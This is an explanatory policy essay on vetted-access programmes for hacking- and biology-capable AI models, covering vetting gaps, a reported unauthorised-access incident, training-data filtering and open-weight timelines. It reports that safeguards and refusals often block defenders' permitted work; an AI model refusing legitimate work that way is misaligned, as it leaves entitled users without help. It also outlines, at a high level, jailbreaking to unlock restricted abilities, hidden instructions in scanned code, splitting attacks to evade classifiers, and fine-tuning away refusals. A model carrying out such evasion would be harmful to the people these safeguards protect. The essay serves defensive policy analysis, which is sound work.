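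Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security staff, also covers GPT-6 Astra, a model that the public can use. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public gets Astra with standard safeguards. Only organisations in Daybreak's higher tier, Red, get it with fewer refusals, and they need separate approval for a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber. In September OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced functions to the lower tier, Blue, after a first group of testers, but by November it was still working on this.

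OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. Sol completed only 2.0 percent under the Daybreak Blue tier, which removes the safeguards around the model, so the remaining refusals must come mostly from the model's training. But the specialised model isn't always more skilled. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. A good jailbreak of Sol could therefore yield much of what OpenAI reserves for approved users.

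Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing because Anthropic can't easily tell professionals from attackers. The company's main solution is the Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded from one tier to three in October. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who can join | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws |
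| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals, but not with Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development, including with Astra |

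Some defenders can also use a restricted model without prompting it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building Mythos into existing security tools. Under the terms of the verification programme, customers of such a product can't direct the model or see its raw output. An attacker therefore can't prompt the model directly, but might still hide instructions in the code that the product scans.

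Both companies run similar programmes for biology. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists it has verified. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its general-purpose models, and directs those that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the applicant must name someone responsible for insider threats, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of the applicant's access. These programmes are for the life sciences, so the chemist may have nowhere to apply. Even if the chemist could apply, a small university might hesitate to accept that liability.

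### Where the checks fail

A developer can use vetting to learn who an applicant is and what they have done. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government photo identification and may also require a live selfie. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements will stop most criminals who want access quickly. But a foreign intelligence service could meet them all by setting up a real company with real staff.

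Anthropic also relies on organisations' own statements about much of their security. Applicants for the two higher tiers attest that they check employees' backgrounds, control the devices they use and restrict outgoing network traffic. A false attestation gives Anthropic grounds to expel the customer, but Anthropic has to find out by other means that it was false.

Attackers can steal an honest user's account. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, which attackers can't steal through a fake login page. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys their programs use to log in, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys. Neither measure helps if an approved user deliberately shares access, or if an attacker takes over a computer that is already logged in.

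Capping the number of users reduces these risks within each organisation, but a large programme still has many users. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others. For an organisation with 25 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5 percent. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places, there would be 5,000 users, and the chance of at least one leak somewhere would be:

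1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A developer should therefore expect leaks and be able to detect them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. It then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or must keep them by law. If a company discovers after three months that an employee has been selling access, the earliest records may be gone.

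Anthropic temporarily exempts eligible organisations from this retention when they use these models for internal work, while it builds a system that will keep the records on the customer's own infrastructure. Classifiers still check this traffic in real time, but a user who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces is harder to catch without stored records. Customers have good reasons to object to retention, however. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts", which would worry a customer such as a foreign bank.

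A developer that notices misuse can revoke access at once, but the user keeps whatever they have saved. Anthropic reserves the right to revoke access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI's biology terms allow it to suspend a customer without a refund.

### The Mythos Preview leak

Fortune (2026) relayed a press report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release in April and still had access about two weeks later. The group reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the group got in through guesswork and third-party access. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its findings.

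David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Giving more people access does make a leak more likely. But if the group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, as the company's statement suggests, stricter vetting of customers would not have kept it out.

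Coordinated disclosure works better for a failure of access controls, such as a flaw in a supplier's login system, than for a jailbreak. The supplier can usually fix such a flaw in one place, and a tester can confirm that the old route no longer works. Restricting a model therefore turns part of the problem into ordinary computer security, where companies have decades of practice, but only as long as the public has no version of the same model to jailbreak.

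### Taking the knowledge out of the model

A model can't output information it has never learned, even if someone defeats every safeguard. This matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker can download one and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of his choice) until it stops refusing harmful requests.

One form of unlearning trains a finished model to give useless answers on selected topics. Unlearning takes relatively little compute, but it may suppress knowledge without erasing it, in which case an attacker can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that existing safeguards added after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the model.

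The study tested filtering instead, which keeps dangerous text out of the training data from the start. It searched documents for terms associated with biological threats, used a classifier to examine the flagged ones, and removed those the classifier judged dangerous. It then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and compared those trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Finally, it tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might.

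The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats. They did more than ten times better than safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is about 2,250 books of 100,000 words each. Someone who has already collected that much text on biological threats needs the model much less.

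However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or a search tool found it. Filtering therefore does little to stop an attacker who has found the right paper and wants help understanding it. It protects best against someone who doesn't know what to look for, and against the leak of facts that are hard to find elsewhere. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless biology left in its training data. The tests measured knowledge related to weapons, not success in a laboratory.

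Filtering training data works better for some subjects than others. Text about nerve agents and dangerous pathogens makes up a tiny part of the data, so a developer can remove much of it and keep the rest of chemistry and biology. Hacking is much harder to separate from legitimate skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing them would probably make the model worse at programming.

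Filtering can also make a model less useful to scientists, because a vaccine researcher may need the information the filter removed. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but it would have to pay for much of the training twice and guard the second model.

Filtering is also a poor way to repair a leak. If the chemist reports a dangerous answer after release, the developer can't remove the source documents from the finished model. It can filter them out of the next model's training data, but it needs a faster fix in the meantime.

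### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting access to a closed model is much less useful once attackers can download an equally capable one. Estimates from 2026 suggest that this happens within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

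Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A four-month lag from that date would end in early August, and a seven-month lag in early November. But an average lag is not enough to predict when open-weight models will gain a particular ability, and they may take longer to match the hardest attacks.

Open-weight models were already close to Fable 5 on easier tasks in June, when Kimi K2.7 matched it in Anthropic's tests of the flaws from Amazon's report. Alex Stamos, who organised the security specialists' letter that month, told Axios that open Chinese models weren't far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws. Neither comparison shows that an open-weight model could carry out a complete attack as Mythos can.

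Four months is enough time to find many flaws. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about eight weeks, or roughly 1,250 a week. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking these flaws, reporting them and getting patches out.

Suppose a partner finds a flaw on day 56 of the restricted release and reports it the same day, and the vendor takes the full 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows. The patch comes out on day 101. If attackers can download an equally capable model after four months, around day 122, customers have about three weeks to install the patch. If such a model takes seven months to become available, customers have about 16 weeks. A company whose computers update automatically can manage with three weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may not.

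Vetted access can still be worthwhile if it helps defenders repair software that millions of people use. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The fix protects people who update Chrome, whether an attacker uses a restricted model, an open-weight model or no model.

A few months helps much less against biological and chemical weapons. Governments could improve DNA screening or buy protective equipment in that time, but they would struggle to develop and distribute a new vaccine. They might do better to persuade developers of open-weight models to filter their training data before the next release. Persuading most of them may not be enough, because a single capable model trained on unfiltered data would stay in circulation permanently, even if someone reported a problem with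 it.

### Who is left out

Restrictions can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers, who don't ask for permission. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 existing or invited partners.

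On the Luta Security website, Katie Moussouris compares restricting access to AI models with US policy in the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption as a munition. She writes that browsers and web services therefore shipped with weak encryption, which made stealing data easy. She argues that the bugs are dangerous, not the models' capabilities, and that defenders should get broad access as quickly as possible. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that writes exploits also helps attackers. Her argument becomes stronger as open-weight models catch up, because restrictions then mostly affect people who follow the rules.

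The October changes address some of this criticism. Individual researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The safeguards may still block approved users' permitted work, and reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target. Independent biologists have fewer options. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers, but the programme accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

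Choosing who gets access also gives developers considerable power. A company could turn down a researcher who had embarrassed it by publishing a jailbreak, and she would find it hard to prove why. The company may also favour its best customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, although OpenAI says a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

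Detailed public criteria like Anthropic's make arbitrary refusals easier to spot. Written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company would help rejected applicants more than letting them reapply after seven days, as Anthropic does. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects such as Glasswing, and such a body could also hear appeals.

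Access is also unequal between countries. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, and after the June suspension a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before Anthropic's foreign partners did. A power company in a country that has poor relations with the US may never get approval, even though criminals can attack it with the same tools they use elsewhere. That country's government would have a good reason to support an open-weight alternative, which would shorten the time for which the restriction delays attackers.

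People in that country benefit when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in an operating system or browser that they also use. But no partner is likely to examine software that a local contractor wrote for the power company. Giving the company's security staff something like Defense Access would help them check that software themselves, with less risk than giving them a model cleared to develop exploits.
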